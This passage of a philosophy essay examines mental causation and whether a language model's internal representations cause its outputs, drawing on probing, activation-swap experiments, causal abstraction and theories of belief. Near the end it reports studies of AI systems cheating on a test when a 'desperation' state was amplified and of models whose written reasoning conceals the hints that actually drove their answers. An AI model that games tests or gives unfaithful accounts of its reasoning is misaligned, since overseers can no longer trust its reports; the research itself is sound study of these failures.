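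One argument against the nominalist is that heavier fruit would have pushed a pointer further even if nobody had ever described any fruit, so the pieces of fruit must differ in some way that doesn't depend on our words. The nominalist can agree that they differ but deny that adding "they have different properties" explains anything. If the nominalist is right, the question that Kim, Yablo, Shoemaker and Heil all try to answer doesn't arise.

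If causes do act in virtue of properties, we need to know which predicates name those properties. David Lewis distinguished two senses of "property" in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). In the first sense, every class of things has a corresponding property, however miscellaneous the class, so being either scarlet or made of cheese is a property. In the second sense, there are far fewer properties, and things that share one resemble each other and have similar powers. Lewis called these *natural* properties. Everyone can agree that "believes that the glass holds water" names a property in the first sense, but there is disagreement about whether it names a natural one. Lewis thought that naturalness comes in degrees and that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics. By that standard, the firing of a neuron isn't perfectly natural either, so it is more useful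 to compare beliefs with the other things that scientists study above the level of physics.

Experiments can help show whether a mental term such as "belief" names a single natural property. The psychologist Brenda Milner studied Henry Molaison, who had lost the ability to form new memories of events after brain surgery. With daily practice, he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he couldn't remember having done it before. Results like this led psychologists to conclude that "memory" covers several capacities that depend on different parts of the brain. The word is still useful, but it doesn't name a single natural property. If "belief" turned out to be like this, we would have less reason to think that beliefs have their effects through the property of being a belief. We would have more reason to think so if the realizers of belief all had similar effects.

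Even complete success of this kind wouldn't settle whether the woman and the Martian share a property, as Shoemaker thinks, or are only in similar states, as Heil thinks. Both philosophers would expect the woman and the Martian to reach for their glasses in the same circumstances, so only argument could decide between the two views.

If Shoemaker is right, nonreductive physicalists have the shared mental property they want, though they still have to explain how it can be a cause without competing with its realizers. On Heil's view there is no such property, but the woman's belief still moves her arm. Which of them is right matters least to those who think causation is dependence, because Heil and Shoemaker can both accept that changing the woman's belief would change what her arm does.

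## Experiments on whether an AI system's internal representations cause its outputs

Nobody can reach into the woman's brain, change only what she believes about the glass, and watch what her arm does. Researchers can come much closer to this with an artificial neural network. They can record every number it calculates, change any of them, and run it again on the same input. These experiments have no bearing on the completeness of the physical, since nobody thinks a computer's outputs need more than its electronics. They test whether what a network does depends on states that seem to represent something, such as the position in a board game. (Whether those states really have content is a further question.)

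A neural network is a calculation organised in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The result is the unit's activation. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights to make the network's outputs more accurate. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network would encode passing judgements in its activations and standing beliefs in its weights. A standing belief is one you hold even when you are asleep, like your belief about the capital of France. The experiments below all change activations.

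A language model is a network that predicts text. It works roughly like this:

1. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers.
2. Each layer adds something to every list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens.
3. After the last layer, it converts the list for the final token into a score for each token in its vocabulary.
4. It picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and starts again.

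Given "The capital of France is", a good language model gives "Paris" the highest score as the next word. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers computed between the input and the scores will stand for, so researchers have to find out. They often treat a list of these numbers as a point in a space with many dimensions. Moving in a given direction means changing the numbers in fixed proportions, and many researchers suspect that networks represent things as directions.

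### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations, such as what language a passage is in. If it predicts correctly on new passages, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also compute much of the answer itself from other information in the activations. For example, a probe that had learned the rules of chess could work out the position on the board from activations that encode only the list of moves.

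Researchers test whether the network uses the information by intervening on the activations that carry it. Suppose a model reads a Spanish passage and answers "Spanish" when asked what language the passage is in.

Researchers could remove the state that seems to represent Spanish, for example by setting the relevant activations to zero. If the model stops answering "Spanish", its answer depended on those activations. But this is crude evidence, because many kinds of damage would stop the model from answering correctly. An unchanged answer isn't conclusive either, since other activations may carry the same information.

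Researchers could instead run the model on a French passage, record the corresponding activations, and copy them into the run on the Spanish passage. If the model now answers "French", that is much better evidence that its representation of the language causes its answer, because random damage would rarely produce that particular answer.

Researchers could also find a direction that distinguishes French passages from others and add it to the activations. If this makes the model answer "French", the later layers respond to that direction. They can vary the amount and don't need a second run, but they may add more of the direction than any real passage would produce.

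Removing a state tests whether the effect goes away without it, which is one of List and Menzies's two conditions. Copying or adding a state tests whether a different state leads to a different effect. These methods, like the experiments on people's plans, can't rule out that a higher-level property causes nothing.

### A board the network never saw

The best-known early experiments used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any of their opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, such as "A4", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It hadn't just memorised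 games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so training had greatly changed the information in the activations. To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then checked whether the network's predictions were legal on the altered board.

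Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read and change the network's representation of the board. Earlier probes had needed a complicated formula because they were trained to detect black and white discs, whereas the network distinguished the discs of the player whose turn it was from the opponent's. When Nanda and colleagues trained a simple probe to detect "mine" and "yours", it classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly. They could also flip a disc in the network's representation by adding a direction to its activations.

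They tried this in 1,000 positions. For each one, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted every illegal move predicted and every legal move missed as an error. The network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone and 0.12 with the 2022 method. When they erased a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

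These results are impressive, but a state that can control the output may not normally do so. If the network works out the position before choosing its moves, the position should be readable from an earlier layer than the moves. In the second half of games, Nanda and colleagues often found the reverse. Yet when they edited the board representation in 1,000 late positions, the moves still followed the edit, with 0.112 errors on average. They suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves. If so, the board representation may sometimes be only a backup, like Billy's rock.

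Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the probing to seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. The first result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one network. High probing accuracy is evidence that the models contain information about the board, but it does not show how, or whether, they use it.

### Swapping Texas for California

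General language models are harder to study than an Othello network, which does one thing and for which researchers know in advance what a sensible representation would contain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might reach this answer by way of Texas, as a person might, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

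A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activation hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activations using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They traced how the features affected one another and found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. Because the replacement is an approximation, they treated the path as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model.

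When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas became weaker, but those for saying the name of a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the Texas features hardly changed, and the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the features that had represented California in a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

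If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, it would be hard to explain why replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California made it answer "Sacramento". The swap doesn't rule out a direct link from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues think the model uses both that link and the route through Texas.

The effect of an intervention can also depend on where in the text it is made. In one experiment, a language model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. Suppressing them there and adding features for "green" changed the likely last word of the second line, but doing the same at other points had no effect.

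Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe are successes. So their study shows that a language model sometimes reaches an answer through an intermediate step, but not how often it does so.

### Words the model is ready to say

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), ran many more swaps and reported how often they failed. The researchers looked for states that a model could put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated how small changes to the activations in a given layer would affect that word's score, either immediately or later in the text. Averaging the results over a thousand texts gave them a direction for each word that tends to make the model say the word in many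 contexts.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The direction for "spider" was strong in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged. For instance, five units of "spider" and one of "ant" would become one of "spider" and five of "ant". After the swap, the model answered 6.

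Adding the direction for "ant" made the model output 6 rather than "ant", even though Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions for their effect on what the model outputs. This suggests that later layers used the representation of the animal to compute the number of legs. Swapping the animals also took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. This is evidence against the explanation that the direction for "spider" happens to include some of the direction for "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

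They repeated the test on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high given how many words a model can choose from, but even the larger models didn't give the expected answer in nearly a third of cases.

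A belief is useful for explaining behaviour partly because it can combine with many different desires and other beliefs. To look for something similar in a model, Gurnee and colleagues swapped its internal representation of "France" for that of "China" in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed all three answers correctly. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the researchers may have changed the wrong directions for number words.

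The most instructive experiment used passages that didn't name the language they were written in. The researchers sometimes asked the model to name the language, or to answer a question that depended on it, such as who was a famous author in that language. Other times they asked it to continue the passage, or to say whether the language changed partway through. The direction for "Spanish" was about equally easy to detect in every case. When they swapped it for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence appeared in the middle.

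This is a clear case in which a state carries information but the model doesn't use that state for a particular task. The model could hardly have continued the passage in Spanish without using the fact that it was in Spanish, so other activations must have carried the same information. One system can therefore have several vehicles for the same content, and an experiment on one of them doesn't show what the others do.

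A search can also miss a representation that the model uses. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the search found no direction for the number of characters. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and the search did find a direction for a number. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. So the model tracked length in a form that the search couldn't detect.

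Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest word directions at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, the model failed almost all the questions with an unstated step. It still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also did better on mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, perhaps because the intermediate results were then in the text. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain its failures.

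A word direction might not be the model's whole representation of a concept. To test this, the researchers averaged the activations for different questions that all required the model to think of the same concept, such as China. They split the result into a part made up of word directions, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the word-direction part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers prevented that swap from altering the word directions. Most of the difference between concepts in the activations therefore had little effect on the answer, which a probe alone could not have shown.

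Researchers have also used this approach on behaviour other than naming the right thing. Stanford's Luo Lab describes a study in which researchers increased the activations associated with desperation in Sonnet 4.5 while it took a test, and it began to cheat. This shows that a state researchers had identified by its connection with a concept can affect behaviour in a way that fits the concept, though it doesn't show that the model felt desperate.

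Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic researchers studying Anthropic's models, so independent checks are valuable. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reports reproducing a small example of the 2026 method on an openly available model.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

The Texas and spider experiments each test one step of a process. To test whether a whole network works according to some simpler description, Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed causal abstraction, which builds on earlier work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. The description, or high-level model, is correct if matching interventions on it and on the network give matching results. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, explain how researchers apply this idea and argue that it isn't enough.

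Suppose a network takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and always outputs their sum. It might add *x* and *y* first, add *y* and *z* first, or add all three at once. The outputs are the same in every case, so we can't tell from them which method the network uses.

We hypothesize that the network first calculates *S* = *x* + *y*, and that a certain group of activations carries *S*. To test this, we run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and record that group of activations. We then run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but copy in the recorded activations. In the algorithm, the matching intervention replaces the base value of *S*, 3, with the source value, 9. The algorithm then outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

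If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed a demanding test. The output would have been 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the copied activations had carried only *x*, 1 + 12 = 13 if they had carried *y* + *z*, 16 if they had carried the total, and 6 if copying them had changed nothing.

We then repeat the test with other pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Here is how four trials might turn out:

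| Base | Source | Algorithm's output after the swap | Network's output after the swap | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 7 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 | Yes |
| 2, 2, 5 | 1, 0, 7 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 0, 4, 1 | 3, 3, 2 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 5, 1, 2 | 2, 7, 0 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 8 | No |

The accuracy is three out of four, or 75%. In the last trial the network gave the answer it would have given without any intervention, so perhaps it handles larger values of *x* differently. A real study would use many more trials and avoid pairs such as (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 6), where *S* is the same, because the network would pass even if the copied activations did nothing.

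This test is close to what Woodward requires of a high-level cause. The sources (4, 5, 7) and (2, 7, 0) both give *S* the value 9, but probably with somewhat different activations. If copying either set of activations into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 12, it doesn't matter how the network realizes the sum. If one gives 12 and the other 10, "setting *S* to 9" is ambiguous, as raising someone's total cholesterol was.

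### States the network never normally enters

All these interventions can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, although its value is zero when the concept is absent. Even an activation copied from a real run can end up alongside activations it wouldn't normally occur with. When "ant" replaced "spider", the prompt still described an animal that spins webs.

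The network's response may then reveal little about how the network normally works. A doctor can make a patient's leg kick by passing a current through a muscle, but that doesn't show that people normally kick this way. In work that Sutter and colleagues cite, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which an intervention seems to change a representation but actually has its effect by activating a dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied that this definition would count some sound explanations as illusions, and that the examples resulted largely from how Makelov's team had trained and tested its interventions.

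Interventions that produce unusual states can still be informative. Some of the altered Othello boards could never arise in legal play, yet the network still predicted the moves that would be legal on them. This is better evidence of a general representation of the board than success on familiar positions would be, because the network can't have learned separate responses to boards it could never encounter. Unusual states are a more serious worry when an intervention has to be very strong or makes the output worse in ways that nobody predicted. In the Texas experiment, the researchers had to use stronger interventions when the replacement wasn't a US state. They suggest that the features for these replacements may fit less naturally into the process, so those results are probably weaker evidence about it.

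### Whether every algorithm fits every network

In the addition example, we assumed that a particular group of units carried *S*. But networks often spread information over many units, so researchers first apply a map that redescribes a layer's activations as a new list of variables, then look for *S* among those. In a method called distributed alignment search, they train the map to make the swaps succeed. A linear map allows *S* to be one or a few directions, though a nonlinear map can be much more complicated.

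Sutter and colleagues prove that, under some fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that performs the task, provided the map can be as complicated as needed. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may lose information about the input, and each layer must have some activations that would lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

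The addition example shows why this might be true. Suppose the network adds *y* and *z* first. Since its activations still contain all the information about the inputs, a complicated enough map can work out *x*, *y* and *z* from them and define a variable equal to *x* + *y*. When we change this variable from 3 to 9, the map can translate the change into whatever activations make the network output 12. The network scores 100%, although only the map added *x* to *y*.

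This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should answer "Juana". The algorithm they tested first determines the order in which the names appear and then chooses one. With a sufficiently complex map, it fitted language models with random weights perfectly, though such models can't do the task. In a simpler test of judging whether pairs of items were equal, a random network scored over 80%.

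Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, when he argued that even a rock runs every program if we are free to choose which of its states stand for which steps. The usual reply is that the rock wouldn't have gone through the right states if the input had been different. That reply doesn't work here, because the maps also give the right results for different inputs.

A better reply is that a map that computes the answer itself should fail on cases it wasn't trained on. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof describes an extreme form of overfitting and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. Researchers can also use only linear maps, which did much worse on random models and improved roughly in step with the model's performance during training.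 Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they can't give a principled reason for preferring linear maps, and there is evidence that networks encode some things nonlinearly.

The result is a weaker objection to Anthropic's experiments than to distributed alignment search. Lindsey and colleagues grouped and labelled their features before they measured the effects of the interventions. Gurnee and colleagues calculated their directions from general text rather than searching for ones that would turn 8 into 6. Directions chosen this way could easily have failed, and sometimes did, so the successes are evidence about the model.

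Difference-making accounts of the mind need a similar restriction. Suppose any collection of brain states could count as realizing a mental state. We could then collect exactly those that lead the woman to reach for the glass, and the resulting "mental state" would make a difference to her reaching even if the brain states had little else in common. Lewis's distinction between natural and miscellaneous properties is meant to exclude such collections. In a network, we can test a proposed grouping of internal states by choosing it in advance and checking whether it predicts the effects of interventions when the network processes new inputs.

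## Whether content explains what an AI system does

When a language model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the output is fixed by the input, the weights and any random number the program draws to choose between likely words. The completeness of the physical is a well-supported hypothesis about people, but engineers built the network so that the corresponding principle, that its arithmetic is enough to produce the output, is true of it. So the problem can't be solved here by giving up completeness, as Baker is willing to do, or by supposing, as a dualist might, that something else intervenes.

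The arithmetic depends on a lower level, where the chips switch tiny currents on and off. These currents are enough to make the word appear on a screen. As with volcanoes, if the state representing Texas did nothing because "it's all just arithmetic", then the multiplications did nothing either, unless multiplying just is a certain pattern of switching. But anyone who defends the arithmetic in this way can't dismiss the representation without asking whether it just is a pattern of activation.

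Most of the main solutions to the exclusion problem allow the Texas state to be a cause, but they differ on fragile representations. Suppose many slightly different sets of activations count as representing Texas because each occurs when the text implies Texas. In a robust network, all of them lead to "Austin", whereas in a fragile one, only the exact set that occurred does, and slightly different sets lead to nonsense.

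| View | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, and Heil and Robb | The representation is a cause if it is identical to the activations | The same |
| Shoemaker and Wilson | It is a cause, because all its realizers share the power to produce "Austin" | It isn't, because only one realizer has that power |
| Yablo, and List and Menzies | It is a cause, and the exact activations are too detailed to be one | Only the exact activations are a cause |
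| Jackson and Pettit | It ensures the answer without producing it | It doesn't even ensure the answer |

If a representation is identical to its vehicle, it causes whatever the vehicle causes, even if the connection between the representation and the effect is fragile. On the other views, the representation causes the effect only if that connection is somewhat robust, which researchers can test by swapping one representation for another.

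### Control variables

List uses a test of this kind in his account of free will. He borrows the idea of a control variable, something whose changes lead to systematic changes in an outcome. If he raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention, not the exact state of his neurons, is a control variable for the movement, because it meets the two conditions for difference-making. For an AI system, List asks whether its actions are always best explained by low-level states, or sometimes by what it represents and its goals. In the second case, its representational states are causes of what it does.

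List sets out criteria but doesn't claim that any current system meets them. He also denies that a system running a deterministic algorithm could not have done otherwise. A complete description of the machine's state may allow only one next step, while a description of its beliefs and goals allows several. He thinks the second description is the relevant one when we ask what an agent could have done.

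List's test seems to count too many systems as agents. A chess program scores the legal moves and plays the best one, so we could say that it chooses. List replies that we can explain the program equally well as a rule that takes each position to the next, so we don't need to treat it as an agent. The same goes for a thermostat. If a system were so complex that nobody could explain it without mentioning beliefs and goals, we would have the same reason to call it an agent as we have to call people agents.

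But what we can explain depends on our tools. If researchers learned to explain a model entirely in terms of its circuits, it would be odd to say that the model had lost control of its actions as a result. List can avoid this result because he treats our need for explanations in terms of content as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Whether a representation makes a difference to an output doesn't depend on our tools. If making a difference is the standard, the chess program's scores are causes too, since changing a score changes the move. So List's reason for excluding the program concerns whether it is an agent, not whether its internal states control what it does.

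Chalmers considers the related objection that we don't need representations to explain an AI system, because we can predict everything it does from its algorithm. He agrees that an explanation based on the algorithm may be possible in principle and may even give better predictions. But he thinks it would be hard for people to follow, wouldn't show why the system acted, and would miss generalizations. The last point is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on human limitations. We can't learn from a list of the multiplications that produced "Austin" that the model would have produced "Sacramento" if it had represented California.

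None of this yet shows that *content* matters. When researchers replace Texas with California, they change numbers in the model's activations. Like the average firing rates in the monkeys' brains, those numbers are a coarser physical or computational fact than the state of every unit. The experiment shows that a vehicle controls the answer, but it leaves open whether the fact that the vehicle is about Texas plays any part in this.

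### Dretske on machines

Dretske thought that the meaning of a designed machine's states doesn't explain what the machine does. In 1985 he argued that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to a mind. A thermostat raises the same problem as the vending machine. As the room cools, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit that turns on the heating. The strip's curvature indicates the temperature, but this helps to explain the thermostat's behaviour only through what its designer knew.

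Nobody connected the Othello network's representation of the board to its moves like this. Each step of its training went roughly as follows:

1. The network predicted the next move in a game, and a program measured the error.
2. The program calculated, for every weight, whether a slight increase would have made the error larger or smaller.
3. The program changed each weight a little in the direction that reduced the error.

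Suppose that early in training, some pattern of activation happens to be slightly stronger when an opponent's disc is on a certain square. Which moves are legal depends partly on that disc, so training strengthens the connections from the pattern to the moves that the disc makes legal. It also adjusts the connections leading into the pattern, so that the pattern tracks the disc more closely. Eventually the pattern controls the predictions because it tracked the disc. The engineers didn't need to know that it tracked anything, and researchers found out afterwards.

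This is much more like the jay than the thermostat. The fact that the pattern tracked a disc is a structuring cause, and it had its effect without passing through a designer's mind. So by Dretske's own standard, his verdict on designed machines doesn't extend to trained ones. The arithmetic is sufficient for each output, but that doesn't stop content from explaining what the system does. In the abstract of his 1999 paper "Mental Causation", Dretske denies that the reasons that explain behaviour cause it. On his view, they explain the connection between two states, while the arithmetic explains the output.

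Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar conclusion in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), where they call training a form of artificial selection. They suggest that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing error. The comparison with selection may undersell their case. Dretske doubted that natural selection explains why a particular jay has the connections it has, but training changes one network step by step, so it is closer to learning. (People mostly use copies of a trained network. A copy still has its connections because of what the original's states tracked during training.)

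One might object that being sick is bad for the jay, whereas a wrong prediction isn't bad for the network. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue that training only reduces an error that outsiders chose to measure, while an organism's drive to stay alive is its own. But a police dog's handler also chooses which smells to reward, and a state of the dog's brain still comes to make the dog sit because that state indicated heroin. The dog does want its treat, whereas it isn't clear that a network wants anything. So the objection gives a reason to doubt that training creates desires, but it doesn't show that what a state tracked was irrelevant to how it came to control the output.

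A more serious problem is that it is unclear what a language model's states track. A state that is active when a passage implies spiders might track spiders, the word "spider", or what people tend to write about spiders. Training would have gone the same way in each case, just as the jay would have learned the same way whether its state was about poison or orange wings. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses two conditions that philosophers often set for an internal state to be about something. The state needs a causal link with the thing, and the system needs a function that involves the world. A language model is linked to spiders through people who saw them and wrote about them. That seems good enough, since we are also linked to Descartes through texts. The second condition is harder to meet, because the model was trained to predict the next piece of text.

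### The same weights by accident

Suppose a faulty disk fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the trained Othello network's weights exactly. This is extremely unlikely but possible. The accidental network would predict the same moves as the trained one. Its predictions would also change in the same way if researchers altered the activations that represent a disc's color in the trained network. But like Swampman, it has no history, so on Dretske's theory its states have no function and represent nothing.

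If Dretske is right, no intervention on a network's activations can detect content, because the results are the same whether the content is there or not. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) objects similarly to historical theories in general. It argues that past encounters between a frog's ancestors and flies are outside the frog, so they can't play a causal role inside it. The paper proposes instead that your state represents snakes and not ropes because, when a rope triggers it, you can in principle discover the mistake. The trained network and the accidental one would get the same result on a test like this, since they would respond to later evidence in the same way.

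Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the broader idea that an internal vehicle gets its content from a suitable causal role, including its causes and effects. If only the present role counts, the two networks represent the same things.

I think the case is less damaging to Dretske than it looks, because there are two things to explain. The first is why the network has connections from this pattern to those moves. The trained network has them because the pattern tracked a disc, and the accidental network has them by luck. The second is why the network gets the moves right in position after position. Both networks do so because the pattern matches the board and the predictions depend on the pattern. This explanation doesn't involve the networks' history. It resembles the explanation of why the woman would have picked up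 her glass wherever the waiter had put it.

Twin Earth raises the same difficulty without an accident. If people there had written exactly the same texts as people here, the same training would have produced a network with the same weights, but its state for "water" would presumably be about XYZ. Both networks have a proper history, yet the difference in content doesn't affect what they write. Chalmers suggests that we can usually avoid the problem, and lose little of the explanation, by describing the content more narrowly, for example as "the clear liquid around here".

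### What would make a state a belief

A state can represent something without being a belief. Chalmers points out that we could know that a system's concepts of an earthquake and a city were active without knowing whether it judged that an earthquake had struck the city, had this as a goal, or was only supposing it. To explain behaviour as we explain the woman's reach, we need to know both a proposition and the system's attitude to it. Chalmers calls the search for such propositions and attitudes *propositional interpretability*. His long-term goal is a "thought log" that would list a system's main judgments and goals as they occur.

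Chalmers finds two ideas in most theories of what fixes a state's content: information, which concerns what normally causes the state, and use, which concerns what the state goes on to cause. Probes mainly test the first and interventions mainly test the second. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model's output also included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which looks like the effect of a changed belief. But when the model was prompted to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, its output didn't name the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers concludes that the edit hadn't reached a robust representation of the fact.

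Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

- **Accuracy.** The states should mostly be right, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** They should fit together, so that a model that represents a claim as true represents its denial as false.
- **Uniformity.** The model should represent truth in the same way across different subjects.
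- **Use.** The model should rely on these states when it produces its outputs.

These conditions are hard to meet. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a sentence as true, and found that the probes failed on simple negations. Such probes may have detected something that correlated with truth in their training sentences rather than the model's own representation of truth.

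Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply several philosophical theories of belief to "language agents", programs that combine a language model with a stored memory and a planning routine. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. Each inhabitant has a file of English sentences recording what it has observed and what it wants, which the language model uses to plan the inhabitant's day. One inhabitant, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and asked what they would like to do there.

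| Theory of belief | What a believer needs | Does the agent pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tendencies to act, and to form further states, that fit the belief | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense in the light of its beliefs and desires | Yes |
| Representationalism | An internal state with the right content and causal powers | Yes, a sentence in its file |
| Wide dispositionalism | The same tendencies, and tendencies to have certain experiences | At best a borderline case if it has no experiences |
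| Psychofunctionalism | States that work as they do in human psychology | Perhaps not |

The representationalist test seems too easy to pass as they apply it. The sentence about the party is in English, and it would mean the same in a file that no program ever opened. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes meaning that people give to a symbol from meaning that a system's states have on their own, and the sentence clearly has the first kind. If it means anything to the agent, that is because of how the language model processes it, so we have to look at the model's own activations again. The dispositionalist test avoids this problem, but it doesn't identify which internal state caused the invitations.

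### Doubts about belief

*Are language models rational?* (2024) presents an argument that no state of a language model is a belief. A belief is defective if it is false. But training adjusts a model's states to fit its data. If most of the data described bats as blind, a state that made the model call bats blind would be working as training shaped it to, even though bats can see. An accurate picture of the world may help a model predict text, but a simpler, inaccurate one would sometimes work better. According to the argument, such states may still represent the world, but unlike beliefs, they are not defective just because they are inaccurate.

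Chalmers replies that developers usually go on to reward true answers, and that good prediction may require mostly true beliefs. The first reply is limited by what the people giving the rewards know, since raters who think bats are blind will reward the wrong answer. Levinstein and Herrmann have a better reply, which List endorses. Accurate beliefs are useful for playing strategic games, investing or finding a route from Prague to Toronto, so these tasks push people towards accuracy, and the same might happen to a model trained only to predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". The sceptic still has a point. People usually give up a belief when they find out it is false, so if a model's states didn't change in response to good evidence, we would have a reason not to call them beliefs, whatever had produced them.

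The evidence that networks have representations can also be doubted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that networks can acquire structured states that track parts of the world, but warns that a mapping between these states and the world doesn't prove that the model represents the world. Two models can arrange their states in similar patterns even though they are sensitive to different properties of the input. Interventions partly answer this worry by showing which patterns a model uses. But when several properties go with a pattern, interventions don't always show which of them the model is responding to.

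Models also give different answers to the same question when users word it differently. Chalmers compares this with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", when a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly doesn't. The comparison seems fair for occasional lapses. But if a model's answers on some subject changed with every rewording, citing a belief would not help us predict them, and we would do better to explain each answer by its prompt.

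Some philosophers think that "belief" and "desire" are too crude even for a science of human beings, and they may suit AI systems still less. Chalmers accepts that we may need new categories. He proposes "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. Researchers can then attribute these attitudes to an AI system without first settling whether it has a mind. But if even a thermostat has them, having them can't be what makes a system's behaviour intelligible in the way a person's is.

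### The reason a model gives and the reason it acts on

Davidson argued that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it *because* of that reason. Researchers can test a version of this in language models, since many models write out their reasoning before they answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice. Chalmers cites this study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), as evidence that written reasoning is often wrong about why a model answered as it did.

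Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to that option, they inferred that it had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

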